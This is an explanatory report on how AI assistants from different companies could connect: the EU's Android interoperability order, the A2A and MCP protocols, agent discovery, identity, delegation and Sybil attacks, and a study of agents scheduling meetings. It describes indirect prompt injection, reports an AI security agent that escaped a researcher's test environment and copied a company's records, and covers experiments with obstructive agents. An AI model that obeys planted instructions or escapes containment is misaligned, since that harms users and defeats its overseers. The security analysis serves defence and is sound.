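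The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* describes each of the 11 features the order covers. They let an assistant respond to its own wake word, see what is on the screen, carry out tasks in other apps and use the phone's computing resources. On an Android phone in Europe, Ana could tell a small company's assistant to schedule a meeting in her calendar app. The assistant could keep working with the screen off, since Ben's assistant may message it at any time. It could also use the Gemini Nano model that comes with some phones, so its maker wouldn't have to fit another model into the phone's limited memory.

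Google has to make these changes in Android 18, the next major version, by 1 August 2027. It has until 1 August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at the same time. The order is legally binding, but the procedure behind it does not provide for fines, so the Commission would have to open a separate investigation into whether Google had complied before it could fine the company.

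Google says the order makes phones less safe. Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026), in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*, set out the objection for Google's Android security team. An assistant that reads an email or a web page may find hidden instructions there and obey them, an attack called indirect prompt injection. The more of the phone the assistant controls, the more harm this can do. They object to three parts of the order in particular:

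- Google may not require apps to qualify before they get continuous access to the microphone, camera and screen.
- For the features where Google may require it, users must have a way to bypass the requirement.
- Outside certifiers can approve an assistant, which Kleidermacher and Liderman say would happen without Google's oversight.

Hidden instructions are a real danger, but they also threaten Gemini, which reads outside material too. The European Commission relies heavily on consent. Users choose what each assistant can access, and outside assistants get sensor data under the same consent conditions as Google's own. Consent is poor protection against a scammer who is persuading someone over the phone to press "allow", which makes the bypass the most worrying of the three parts.

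The complaint about outside certifiers is less convincing. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis of the order, finds that Google approves the certifiers and can revoke certifications. Google can also temporarily suspend an assistant if it has consistent evidence that the assistant may cause serious and immediate harm. *Keeping the Gate* argues that the order leaves Google too much power. Google may require certification for five features, including screen automation and taking actions in other apps, and these five are nearly the same features that a competing assistant needs most. Some conditions are also vague. For instance, an assistant must be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", which is harder for the Commission to check than whether an API works.

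How open Android becomes will therefore depend heavily on the certification terms. Google must publish a draft by 1 February 2027 and the final terms by 1 May, when it must start accepting applications. It must decide on each application within four weeks. The certification is probably working as intended if small companies' assistants pass at about the same rate as large companies', but it is probably protecting Gemini from competition if many applicants fail on conditions that nobody can measure.

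Google has appealed to the EU's General Court, citing privacy and security, according to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*. Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026) reported on 29 September that Google also argues Android is already open to other services. An appeal to that court does not automatically suspend an order, so Google has to keep preparing to comply unless the judges suspend it.

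Dirk Auer, quoted in ICLE's *EU's Android AI Mandate Could Leave Europeans With Less Choice* (2026), argues that the order could backfire and leave Europeans with fewer assistants. A dispute between Apple and the Commission shows how this might happen. MacRumors (2026) reports that Apple said EU regulators had rejected all its proposals for introducing its new Siri AI, including a system that would let other companies' assistants safely use the same capabilities. The Commission replied that Apple had failed to develop a solution that met EU privacy and security standards and had asked for a blanket exemption. Whichever side is right, users can go without a feature, at least for a time, if a company would rather withhold it than share it.

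The Android order opens the phone and its apps to outside assistants. Its main limitation for a network of assistants is that it doesn't require Gemini to answer their messages. The DMA already requires large messaging services to connect with smaller ones, so the EU could conceivably impose a similar duty on assistants.

### Support for A2A and the crowd on Moltbook

A2A, a protocol that lets one agent find another and hand it a task, has plenty of official support. Google released it in April 2025 with more than 50 partner companies. By June, when the non-profit Linux Foundation took it over, more than 100 companies supported it. Marro and Torr consider the handover progress, because a protocol that one company controls could become a new source of lock-in.

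A list of A2A's supporters is weak evidence that companies use it with one another. A software maker may add A2A because a few customers asked for it, and those customers may use it only to connect their own agents. Better evidence of an open network would be the number of companies whose agents accept tasks from the agents of companies they have no prior contract with, and how many of those tasks get completed.

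MCP, the protocol for connecting an agent to tools and data, had an easier start. Anthropic released it in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google had both announced support by April 2025. A company that connects its assistant to a calendar through MCP benefits at once, whatever other companies' assistants do, but it gets little from opening its assistant to outsiders through A2A until other companies' assistants start using it.

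Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened in late January 2026, showed what can happen when joining takes almost no effort. Agents, many of them running on OpenClaw, could post, comment and vote, while people were only supposed to watch. Within days the site displayed a count of about 1.5 million registered agents. The security company Wiz then found an exposed database showing that only about 17,000 people owned those accounts, an average of 88 agents each. The site had no reliable way to check that an account belonged to an AI, and the database contained keys that a stranger could have used to take over other people's agents.

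The agents also didn't talk to one another much. David Holtz of Columbia University analysed the site's first three and a half days and found that more than nine in ten comments received no reply. About a third of the messages were exact copies of others. In March Meta, which keeps its own assistants apart, bought Moltbook, the best-known place where agents met.

Moltbook is good evidence that the number of registrations is a useless measure of a network when one person can create any number of accounts. It is weaker evidence about whether assistants will cooperate when they have a reason to, because most agents on Moltbook had nothing to arrange with each other. Ana's assistant, by contrast, is trying to book a meeting and needs answers from seven other assistants.

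### How many people have to join first

A network of assistants has a problem that a chatbot doesn't: the first person to join has nobody to reach. Suppose Ana has 40 regular contacts. Each one whose assistant hers can reach saves her 50 cents' worth of effort a month, and an assistant with a network connection costs $5 a month. If a share *s* of her contacts have joined, her monthly gain from joining is:

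40 × *s* × $0.50 − $5 = $20*s* − $5

This is positive once *s* exceeds one quarter, or ten contacts. If everyone is in Ana's position, a network that stays below a quarter shrinks, because members pay more than they get back. Above a quarter, it grows until everybody has joined and each member gains $15 a month. Economists call this tipping point critical mass. Both "nobody joins" and "everybody joins" are stable, so people can remain stuck at the first even though they would all prefer the second. Better models won't necessarily fix this coordination failure.

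Real people differ in how readily they join, which makes the tipping point less sharp. Somebody who organises a sports club may join when few others have, which makes joining more attractive to the club's members. The share of a person's own contacts who have joined also matters. A network with 2% of the population can work well for a group of friends who all belong to it, so a builder will usually do better by recruiting whole clubs, offices or families than the same number of scattered users.

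Access through ordinary websites lowers the threshold because it makes an assistant useful before anyone else has one. If Ana's assistant can book restaurants and return parcels through websites, and this is worth $3 a month to her, she needs only four contacts with assistants to make up the other $2.

| Monthly value of what the assistant does through websites | Contacts who must have joined | Share of 40 contacts |
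|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10 | 25% |
| $1 | 8 | 20% |
| $3 | 4 | 10% |
| $5 | 0 | 0% |

The disputes over Comet and Doubao therefore matter even to people who never shop through an assistant. If apps and websites block assistants and the value of Ana's errands falls from $3 to $1, she needs eight contacts instead of four.

Website access can also work against a network. Suppose Ana already has an assistant and the $5 is an extra charge for connecting it to others. If her assistant can already get 10 of the 50 cents per contact by sending emails and filling in booking pages, the connection adds only 40 cents per contact, so she needs 13 contacts on the network instead of 10. A builder can avoid most of this problem by including the connection with an assistant that people want anyway, rather than charging for it separately.

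Large companies can get past critical mass more easily than others, since they can offer assistants free and connect all their users at once. But they have less reason than small companies to connect with competitors. Suppose 24 of Ana's 40 contacts use one large company's assistants, 4 use a small company's and the rest have none. Without a link between the companies, the contacts she can reach are worth $12 a month to her if she uses the large company's assistant and $2 if she uses the small company's. With a link, they are worth $14 either way. The link therefore adds $12 a month for a customer of the small company and $2 for a customer of the large one, and it removes the $10 advantage that kept the large company's customers from switching.

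The large company may therefore refuse a link that would make every user better off. The small company could offer to pay for the link, or a regulator could require it. If instead four companies each serve ten of Ana's contacts, a link among all four raises the value from $5 to $20 whichever one she uses, and none of them has a lead to protect. An open network is thus more likely to form among several assistants of similar size than in a market that one company already dominates.

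## Finding another assistant, checking whom it acts for and handing it work

Even if the companies behind the eight friends' assistants agree to let them deal with one another, the assistants need a common way to exchange requests. Connecting every pair of 20 companies separately would take 20 × 19 ÷ 2 = 190 connections, and a twenty-first company would add 20 more. With a shared protocol, each company writes one adapter between its system and the protocol, so 20 companies need 20 adapters and a twenty-first adds one.

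A2A is the most developed protocol for this job. It covers how an assistant describes itself, takes on a piece of work and returns the result. It does much less to help Ana's assistant find Ben's or check that the assistant it finds acts for Ben.

### One request, step by step

In A2A, the client is the agent that requests work, and the remote agent is the one that does it. When Ana's assistant requests Ben's free times from his assistant, hers is the client and his is the remote agent. Ghumare's *A2A v1.0 Builder's Guide Part 1* reduces the protocol to four objects: the Agent Card, the message, the task and the artifact.

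Ana's assistant starts by fetching the Agent Card for Ben's, a short file that describes the agent in a form programs can read. The file normally sits at a fixed location on the agent's web domain. Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, lists its main fields:

- the agent's name, a description and its provider
- the addresses where it takes requests, in order of preference, each with a protocol version and a way of encoding messages
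- its capabilities, such as whether it can stream its progress or send notifications
- the ways in which a client can authenticate, or prove who it is
- its skills, such as finding a meeting time, each with a description, example requests and the formats it accepts

The client goes down the list of addresses and uses the first one it supports. A2A's three standard encodings must all offer the same functions, so the choice doesn't limit what the assistants can do. The skills deserve more care, because other agents read them when deciding where to send work. Ghumare compares the example requests to "product copy". The agent's owner writes these examples, so they show what the agent is for but not how well it performs.

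Next, Ana's assistant authenticates with a secret key, a login service or a certificate, depending on what Ben's card accepts. It then sends a message with one or more parts, each holding text, a file or structured data. For example, it might ask for two free hours next week in one part and list the times the room is available in another.

Ben's assistant can answer at once with a message of its own. If the work will take longer, it creates a task with its own identifier. A task can be in any of eight states:

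| State | What it would mean for Ana's request |
|---|---|
| Submitted | Ben's assistant has the request but hasn't started on it |
| Working | It is checking Ben's calendar |
| Input required | It needs to know more, such as where the room is |
| Authentication required | It needs a credential, such as access to the group's list of rooms |
| Completed | It has returned the times when Ben is free |
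| Failed | It could not open Ben's calendar |
| Cancelled | Ana's assistant has withdrawn the request |
| Rejected | It won't do the work, perhaps because Ben takes no requests from strangers |

Once a task has completed, failed, been cancelled or been rejected, it accepts no more messages. If the room becomes unavailable after Ben's assistant has finished, Ana's assistant has to start a new task. It can give both tasks the same context identifier so Ben's assistant can tell they are related.

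The output of a task is called an artifact, here a list of Ben's free times. Ana's assistant can keep the connection open until the artifact arrives, check on the task from time to time, receive a stream of updates, or give Ben's assistant a web address for notifications. Notifications are hard to deliver to an assistant on a phone because other computers usually can't reach a phone directly. Ana's assistant can check on its own requests instead, but it needs a server to accept requests from her friends. Even if Ana runs the model on her phone to keep her data there, she still depends on someone else's server.

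The A2A project froze version 1.0 on 12 March 2026. By November the stable version was 1.0.1, and version 1.1 was a release candidate. Moving to 1.0 breaks older software. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0* lists the differences. For example, a card now holds several addresses instead of one, and the label "working" has become "TASK_STATE_WORKING", so an older program may not recognise that a task is running. The official JavaScript tools did not support 1.0 until July, four months after the freeze. A builder should therefore support both 0.3 and 1.0 for a while. The project's sample card does this by listing every encoding once for each version.

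### MCP and the tools behind an assistant

While the task is in the "working" state, Ben's assistant has to read his calendar, and it may use MCP for this. In MCP, a program called a server provides access to a tool or a source of data. The server lists what it offers for the assistant, with a description of each tool and the format for using it. The assistant's model picks a tool, the assistant's software calls it, and the result goes back to the model.

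Ana's assistant sees none of this. A2A treats the remote agent as opaque, so the client can't see its tools, memory, model or plan. One exchange can therefore use both protocols, with A2A between the two assistants and MCP between each assistant and its own tools. A July 2026 revision of MCP made this division clearer. MCP servers no longer have to store session state, because each request carries the information they need. Support for long-running tasks also became an optional extension.

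In principle, Ben could let Ana's assistant connect to his calendar through MCP and skip his own assistant. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, engineers at Eon, a cloud data company, give a good rule for choosing between MCP and A2A, which is to decide who should interpret the answer. With MCP, Ana's assistant would receive Ben's entries and have to guess whether "clinic, 2 p.m." can move. If it asked Ben's assistant through A2A instead, Ben's assistant would interpret the entry and return only the times, keeping his medical reason private.

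Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* that opacity makes agents harder to debug and verify, and makes it harder to establish who is liable for a mistake. If Ben's assistant offers only Tuesday, Ana's can't tell whether Ben is busy on Thursday or his assistant misread the calendar. Xiong and colleagues conclude that real use will need fuller records than A2A alone guarantees.

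### Ways to find an assistant

Ana already knows Ben, but she doesn't know who has a room to rent. Finding a particular person's assistant is a different problem from finding any assistant that can do a certain job, and the best method for one may work poorly for the other.

A client can use a card at a fixed location only if it already knows the agent's domain or can look it up in a catalogue, as Jakab and Brockners (2026) point out. *Zero-Configuration Agent Discovery* is their draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Between friends the problem is easy to solve, because Ben can text Ana the address of his assistant's card, as people now exchange phone numbers.

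A company that runs assistants for millions of people can't put all their cards at one fixed location, so it has to give each user's card its own address. If strangers can guess the address from Ben's name, they can learn that he has an assistant and send it requests. An unguessable address that he shares only with contacts avoids this. A2A also lets an agent show a short card to everybody and a fuller one to authenticated clients, so the public card doesn't have to mention what his assistant can do with his calendar.

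Jakab and Brockners describe a way to find agents on a local network with multicast DNS, which laptops use to find nearby printers. This would work if the eight friends were all in the same house, but not if Ben were across town.

A registry, a searchable directory in which owners list what their agents do, is more useful for finding a room. AGNTCY, an open-source project for connecting agents, includes one called Agent Directory. Like the owner of a walled garden, a registry's operator can keep out fraudulent landlords but also competitors.

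A2A lets clients get cards from a registry but doesn't standardize how they query it. If landlords list their rooms in 20 registries that all work differently, Ana's assistant needs 20 adapters to search them, but only one to talk to the agents it finds. According to a problem statement submitted to the IETF, discovery now relies on proprietary directories or on people entering addresses by hand.

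An open index would give everyone a common place to look. *AONA* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such proposal, the NANDA index. It keeps an agent's permanent identifier separate from details that change, such as its address. If Ben moved from one company's assistant to another's, he could keep the identifier, and Ana's assistant would look up the new details. This would make it easier to switch companies, much as keeping a phone number makes it easier to switch carriers. The index is also meant to allow private lookups and let clients verify claims about an agent's abilities.

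The obvious alternative is the domain name system (DNS), the existing directory that turns web names into network addresses. Xu and colleagues object that DNS updates too slowly, holds too little information, can't handle billions of changing agents and verifies only who owns a domain. The first three objections are weak for personal assistants, because DNS only has to lead to the right company's server, which can hold an up-to-date card for each user. Email already works this way, with DNS directing messages to a company's mail server without listing every mailbox. The last objection is stronger, because owning a domain doesn't prove that an assistant acts for Ben.

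NANDA's weakness is governance. Somebody has to run the index, pay for it and settle disputes over identifiers, and Xu and colleagues say that proposals like this leave these matters largely undefined. Their own design addresses this by adding a hierarchy of management, registry and discovery servers, but companies and governments would still have to agree on who runs the servers at the top.

A peer-to-peer network needs no directory. In the design proposed in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), Ana's assistant would send a short summary of her request to other assistants, which would pass it on. Each recipient would use its language model to judge whether the request was relevant, and those that could help would connect to Ana's assistant to discuss the details.

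No company could keep an assistant out of such a network, but judging all the requests would take a lot of computation. If a million assistants each announced one request a day and every announcement reached every assistant, they would make a trillion judgements a day. Zhang and colleagues try to avoid this by filtering requests early and spreading them mainly among assistants with related interests. Their evidence on discovery comes from simulations, so the amount of computation a real network would need is still unknown. Ana would also lose some privacy, because a summary has to reveal enough of her plans for strangers to judge whether they can help.

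For now, a builder can let people exchange card addresses directly and use registries to find businesses. Peer-to-peer announcements make more sense for requests that no registry has a category for, such as finding a band that would give up its booking for $12.

### Proving whom an assistant acts for

Suppose Ana's assistant finds a card with Ben's name on it. Before relying on a reply, Ana's assistant needs to verify that the reply comes from the assistant described on the card, that this assistant acts for Ben, and that Ben has authorised what it offers.

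Digital signatures let Ana's assistant check where a reply comes from. Ben's assistant holds a private key, which is a secret number, and publishes a matching public key. Ana's assistant sends it a fresh random number. Ben's assistant signs the random number with the private key, and Ana's assistant checks the signature with the public key. Because the random number is new each time, an eavesdropper can't reuse an old answer.

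A correct signature shows only that the other side holds the private key. An impostor can write a card with Ben's name and its own public key, and pass the same test. Ana's assistant has to get Ben's public key from a source it trusts, such as Ben himself or a company that has checked Ben's account. The certificates that secure ordinary websites don't solve this because they identify the company's domain, not the user.

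To show that the assistant acts for Ben, somebody has to link its key to him. Ben, or a company he has logged in to, can sign a statement that names the assistant, lists what it may do and gives an expiry date. OAuth, one of the authentication methods A2A supports, works similarly. Ben logs in to a service and approves a request, and the service issues a token, a digital pass that covers only what he approved. This works well for giving Ben's assistant access to his own calendar. It is harder for Ana's assistant to check whether Ben's can commit him to a payment, because her assistant has to recognise and trust whichever company issued the token.

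Permission often has to travel further. An equal share of the $240 room is $30, so Ben might let his assistant agree to any meeting next week and spend up to $30. His assistant might then ask a booking agent to reserve a place on Thursday for at most $30, and the booking agent might pass the payment to a third agent. The landlord's assistant can check this chain by confirming that:

- a valid signature connects each agent to the one before it, back to Ben
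- no agent has passed on more authority than it received, so the booking agent can't turn $30 into $50 or Thursday into any day
- no permission has expired or been withdrawn

Sarker (2026) says that neither MCP nor A2A defines delegation chains that others can verify. A proposal at the IETF, *Agent Communication Protocols*, would give each agent an identity separate from its user's and tokens for the specific operations the user permits. According to the proposal, this would probably require changes to OAuth and to WIMSE, an IETF effort on identifying software.

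The hardest of the three checks is whether a permission has been withdrawn. At a meeting in Vienna in July, recorded in the IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026), Pamela Dingle noted that revoking an agent's session is much harder than starting it, especially if the agent is no longer available. Short expiry times help. If Ben's permission lasts an hour, anyone who steals it has at most an hour to use it, but Ben's assistant must keep renewing it and can't act if it expires while the issuer is offline. Stephen Farrell warned at the same meeting that nobody had yet demonstrated a safe way to pass such complicated authorisation information around.

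Some researchers want to identify an agent's code as well as its user. The Binding Agent ID (BAID) framework recognises a person from biometrics on their own device and links them to the exact program their agent runs. This would expose a company that secretly replaced the program. It wouldn't show that the program was any good, and a company that updates its assistants every week would have to renew the link every week.

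A network also needs a way to identify who is responsible for an agent after its tokens have expired. On 30 October 2026 an intruder copied a large number of records from a sales tool at WorkOS, which makes login software. According to CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name*, the intruder was an AI security agent that had escaped from a researcher's test environment. WorkOS could not trace the agent's owner, and learned who it was only because the researcher read the company's notice and came forward.

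The incident is a good argument for permanently recording who owns an agent, but a weaker one for any particular naming standard, because an escaped agent has no reason to give its name. A standard helps only if services refuse agents that don't identify themselves, and until the standard was widely used, this would also shut out many harmless agents.

### What Eon had to add

Eon uses A2A in Buzz, an assistant that answers questions about companies' data. About twenty of Buzz's specialist agents run in one service and don't need a protocol between them. Others had to run elsewhere, including agents that Eon's customers might build, whose code Eon would never see.

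The Agent Card turned out to be the most useful part of A2A. Once a customer's administrator enters an agent's address and credentials, Buzz can send that agent the next question without new code from Eon. Eon added a setting that separates agents Buzz may choose by itself from those it may use only when a person names them. Eon also checks every address customers enter, so that nobody can use Buzz to reach a server inside Eon's network.

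However, A2A had no standard place to state who was asking, which can affect the right answer. For example, two teams may define "active customer" differently, and an employee should see only the data that their role allows. Eon worked around the problem by writing the user's identity into the context identifier, the field that groups related tasks. The remote agent then looks up the data with that user's access rights.

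This is reasonable when one company controls both ends, but it would be dangerous between Ana's company and Ben's, because anyone can type Ana's name into an identifier. Version 1.0 also tells clients not to invent context identifiers unless they understand how the other side will process them. Assistants from different companies would instead need a signed statement of identity in a field they all recognise.

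The biggest gap Eon found was that A2A carried too little provenance, which is information about where an answer came from. If Buzz reports that tasks "succeeded 41,203 times last week", a colleague can't check the figure without knowing which data and definitions produced it. Eon wrote an extension to A2A that sends this information with the answer. Ana has a simpler need for provenance, since "Ben is free on Thursday" is more reliable if Ben confirmed it than if his assistant saw an empty space in his calendar.

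Three more problems appeared in production, but the team says it would choose A2A again. Its experience is good evidence that a card is enough to connect an agent the builder has never seen, but much weaker evidence about dealing with agents nobody has vetted, because an administrator had approved each outside agent and supplied its credentials.

### One party posing as many

In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many, usually to gain influence or escape punishment. Suppose the friends' assistants vote on which room to rent. Two friends prefer one landlord's room and six prefer another. If the first landlord gets five fake assistants into the vote, that landlord's room wins 7 to 6.

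Signatures don't prevent this, because each false assistant can have its own valid key. Limiting the number of assistants per person is also the wrong rule. Ana may have one assistant for work and another at home, which is honest as long as the two share one vote. The network has to count principals, so it has to find out whether two assistants belong to the same person, and every way of doing that burdens honest people in some way.

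| Remedy | What another false identity costs the attacker | What an honest person gives up |
|---|---|---|
| An invitation from a member | Persuading a member to vouch for it | Some privacy about who knows whom |
| A phone number | The price of another number | An identifier that links their activities |
| A fee | The fee | The money and, usually, an anonymous way to join |
| An identity document | A forged or stolen document | Their legal name, or any chance to join if they have no papers |
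| A face or iris scan | Another person willing to be scanned | Biometric data that they can't change after a leak |

Invitations are enough for the eight friends. Ana invites seven people she knows, each invitation admits one person, and the group learns nothing new.

Invitations don't work for a public market where most participants are strangers, and fees often work badly. If joining the vote cost $10, the landlord would pay $50 for five false assistants and still profit from a $240 booking. The fee would have to be at least $48 to remove the whole gain, and the eight friends would then pay $384 in fees to choose a $240 room.

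Anonymous credentials offer a better balance. An issuer checks once that Ben is a real person who doesn't already have a credential. His assistant can then prove mathematically that it holds a valid credential without revealing which one. The proof produces a pseudonym that stays the same within a group but differs from one group to another. If Ben tried to join the vote twice, the same pseudonym would appear twice, but a landlord who saw his pseudonyms in two groups couldn't tell that they belonged to the same person.

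The issuer still has to see a document or a scan at the start, and people can sell or lend their credentials. Strong anonymity also makes it harder to find the person responsible when an assistant causes harm. A builder should demand more proof as the stakes rise. An invitation is enough for choosing a meeting time, but an assistant that takes deposits from strangers should have a verified owner whom a court can find. Reputation can help, but only if a dishonest assistant can't escape a bad record by changing its name.

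### The rival standards

A2A and MCP now both belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation that Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded in December 2025. Anthropic gave the foundation MCP, and A2A joined on 17 August 2026. IBM's competing Agent Communication Protocol had merged into A2A a year earlier.

Common ownership makes it less likely that the two protocols will develop overlapping features or that one company will change either to suit itself. Xiong and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, value neutral control because it provides a settled process for releasing new versions and testing whether software follows the rules. But neutral control doesn't oblige any member to accept requests from another company's assistants.

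AGNTCY, which Cisco started, has been part of the Linux Foundation since July 2025. It covers more than A2A does, with a common format for describing agents, a directory, an identity system and a messaging system called SLIM. Its original plan also included its own protocol for calling agents, which overlaps with A2A. Xiong and colleagues treat its directory and messaging as additions to A2A and MCP, and a builder can use them that way. The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) also adds identity and discovery, and it lets two agents negotiate which format to use.

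Ecma International, the body that standardises JavaScript, approved the Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP) in December 2025. NLIP defines a common envelope for messages in ordinary language and other kinds of content, and relies on the agents' models to interpret them. FIPA's message types also had the backing of a formal standards body in 2002, but the web did not adopt them.

The IETF's work is at an earlier stage, and its documents are easy to misread. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, which expires after six months unless someone renews it. *Internet of Agents Protocol (IoA Protocol) for Heterogeneous Agent Collaboration* (Yang, Liu and Wang, 2025), a draft that was due to expire in January 2026, proposed a system with a central registry, automatic team formation and rules for whose turn it is to speak. A builder who finds such a draft should check its date and whether a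 working group has adopted it.

The IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026), or DAWN, is an active group with an approved charter. It will work on how a client discovers an agent's public properties, such as how to reach it and what it offers. IETF reviewer Charles Eckel welcomed the decision to leave out permanent identifiers and most of trust management, which other groups can handle. In July, Eric Rescorla had complained in the meeting chat that the group would solve an easy problem but "have no plan to solve anything difficult" (IETF, 2026). Both have a point. A narrow group is more likely to finish, but its standard could help Ana's assistant find a card with Ben's name without helping it tell whether the card is really his.

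Plans for a broader IETF group on communication between agents are less certain. In a non-binding show of hands at the Vienna meeting, participants favoured forming one by 154 to 51 but rejected its proposed initial scope by 124 to 38. While 137 people were willing to write or review documents, only 42 said they would implement the resulting protocols, which is a bad sign because protocols spread through working software. One participant also asked why A2A and MCP, which already track context, would be rebuilt on something new.

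Competition is strongest over how to name agents. Domain Brief's *Ein halbes Dutzend Vorschläge will KI-Agenten ins Adressbuch des Internets schreiben* describes about half a dozen proposals that use DNS to find or identify agents, several of them from companies in the domain business. Verisign proposes new types of DNS record that list agents and how to connect to them. Identity Digital's DNSid has the narrower aim of identifying who is accountable for an agent, even after the agent's keys change, through a signed record that the owner publishes.

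The Agent Name Service, which began at the domain seller GoDaddy, combines naming, discovery and identity. It has the strongest institutional support of these proposals, having become a Linux Foundation project on 10 November 2026 with eleven named backers, including Cisco, Cloudflare and Salesforce. But its software is still at an early stage. In June the Cloud Security Alliance found in a review that the reference version used mock cryptography for demonstration, so it couldn't have verified anyone's identity. These companies also stand to sell more names if every agent needs one, so it is reasonable to ask whether Ben's assistant needs its own domain name or only an account at a company that has one.

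A builder starting now can be reasonably confident using A2A between assistants and MCP for tools. Standards for naming and identity are less settled, so it makes sense to keep the code that handles them separate, where the builder can replace it without changing the rest.

### What to say, when to stop and who gains

A2A specifies the form of a message, but the assistants have to work out what it means. Unlike messages in KQML, the agent language of the 1990s, A2A messages aren't labelled as questions, assertions or commands. If Ben's assistant writes "Thursday at six works", it might mean that his calendar is empty then, that he would probably accept, or that he has promised to come. A better model can't recover a commitment the sender left vague. A builder can add structured fields for an offer, an acceptance and a deadline, but assistants from other companies have to adopt the same fields,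 a small version of the old problem of shared ontologies.

The eight task states also apply to only one piece of work between two agents. Ana's assistant could complete seven tasks, one for each friend, and still not have found a time that suits everybody. After completing a task, the assistants can open another to discuss the result, and then another, so the builder has to set limits on rounds, time and spending, and decide what happens when the assistants reach them.

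Stopping a task early is hard once agents have passed work on. Presenters at the Vienna meeting gave the example of a traveller who cancels a hotel but keeps the flight. If the friends drop the caterer but keep the room, the cancellation has to reach every agent that was working on the food, perhaps through several companies, without affecting the room booking. A2A lets a client cancel a task it started, but the agent that received the task has to pass the cancellation on to any agents it gave work to.

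Xu and colleagues note that A2A leaves incentives to other layers. The protocol delivers messages whether or not they are true, so Ben's assistant may have a genuine key, his permission and a verified owner, and still understate what the room is worth to him to make the others pay more of the $240.

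## Reaching agreement among several assistants

Ana's assistant can now find the other seven, check whom they act for and send them requests, but the group may still fail to agree on a time. The professor's agent had no trouble reaching the seven teaching assistants, but it failed to arrange a meeting with them in eight runs out of ten.

That result comes from a larger study at the University of Washington. Chugh and colleagues gave OpenClaw agents two scheduling jobs. In the first, several students each want a half-hour with a professor, whose calendar also includes time for grant writing and revising papers. In the second, the professor's agent has to find one half-hour for a staff meeting with several teaching assistants, whose classes leave them few free times in common. A single agent that could see all the calendars could do either job.

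The researchers tried both jobs with one, three, five and seven students or teaching assistants, ten times in each setting. In one configuration, GPT-5.4 ran every agent. In the other, Claude Opus 4.8 ran one agent, usually the professor's, and GPT-5.4 ran the rest. The agents had goals, calendars and messaging tools, but no advice on how to conduct the conversation. A trial succeeded only if everyone agreed on the times and kept the commitments already in their calendars.

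### Why honest agents failed

A model's context is the text it works from when it writes. In the first experiment, each agent kept a separate context for every agent it talked to, so the professor's agent couldn't see one teaching assistant's messages while it answered another. In the second, each agent had one context for all its conversations. In the third, which covered only the staff meeting, the agents wrote in a group channel that delivered every message to everyone in the same order. These are the results with five teaching assistants:

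| How the agents talked | Successes, GPT-5.4 only | Messages per run, GPT-5.4 only | Successes with one Opus 4.8 agent | Messages per run with one Opus 4.8 agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate contexts | 3 of 10 | 242 | 0 of 10 | 126 |
| One shared context | 5 of 10 | 237 | 9 of 10 | 204 |
| Group channel | 6 of 10 | 10 | 8 of 10 | 46 |

Separate contexts hurt performance most when Opus ran the professor's agent. It tended to start by asking everyone when they were free, which is a sensible plan, but it couldn't combine the answers. Some runs went on without a decision, and others ended in split bookings, with teaching assistants given different times for the same meeting. This configuration failed in all 30 runs with three or more teaching assistants. GPT-5.4 more often proposed a time immediately, a cruder plan that doesn't require combining answers if the time suits everyone.

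Sharing the context fixed most of this. With seven teaching assistants, the configuration with Opus went from never succeeding to succeeding nine times in ten. Much of the apparent inability to coordinate was therefore a memory problem, which a builder can fix without a better model. But with everything in one context, the professor's agent often sent students updates about meetings that didn't involve them. If Ana's assistant keeps all its conversations together, it could just as easily tell the landlord something it heard from Ben's assistant.

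Ten runs per setting are enough to establish a change from zero successes to nine, but not the smaller differences. A group of agents with a true success rate of 70% will succeed in nine or ten runs out of ten about 15% of the time. With five teaching assistants, moving from a shared context to the group channel added one success in one configuration and removed one in the other, which could easily be chance.

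The clearer result is that the agents sent far more messages than they needed. Even with one student and one professor, GPT-5.4 agents exchanged 162 messages on average to arrange a meeting that needs only a few. They booked the meeting in all ten runs, but then got stuck in acknowledgement loops, thanking each other or confirming each other's last confirmation. Neither stopped, because both tried to answer every message by default. The success rate does not reflect these extra messages, which add to the cost of computing.

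The one-to-one meetings failed for a different reason. The professor's agent usually gave out times in the order students asked, so with separate contexts and five students, both configurations succeeded in only six runs out of ten. Suppose the professor is free on Monday and Tuesday. The first student can come on either day and gets Monday. The second can come only on Monday, and the agent turns that student down instead of moving the first to Tuesday.

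The group channel removed most of the repetition, since an agent no longer had to write nearly the same message to each participant. But it introduced the problem of crossed replies, which grows with the number of participants. Suppose Ana's assistant proposes Tuesday to the assistants of her friends Ben and Cara. Ben's accepts Tuesday while Cara's asks for Thursday. Each then reads the other's message and gives way, so Ben's switches to Thursday just as Cara's switches to Tuesday. This can happen even though the channel delivers messages to everyone in the same order, because each assistant began its reply before the other's arrived.

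Better instructions might have prevented these problems, and Chugh and colleagues accept that general guidelines might reduce the acknowledgement loops. *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence, since its agents had negotiation guidelines and a limited number of turns. Groups of five agents with private calendars had to schedule five meetings one after another, each with three participants. The seven models tested sent only three or four messages per participant for each meeting they scheduled, so the loops had largely gone. They still scheduled only 77% to 93% of the meetings. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but instructions seem to reduce unnecessary messages more reliably than they produce agreement.

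### What one faulty agent could do

Three more experiments in the Washington study included agents that worked against the others. In the first, one teaching assistant's agent always answered promptly but gave a reason why its principal couldn't come. With seven teaching assistants in the group channel, the other agents booked the meeting in one run out of ten when GPT-5.4 ran every agent, and in three out of ten in the configuration with Opus. No setting did better than six out of ten.

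The agents had no instructions about how many attendees were enough or who could postpone the meeting. When GPT-5.4 ran the professor's agent, it often booked a time and then cancelled it after the objection. Opus often left the meeting unbooked while it waited for the professor to decide. In the runs that succeeded, the agent booked a time within the week and only then asked the professor whether to postpone.

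The next experiment tested pressure and false claims:

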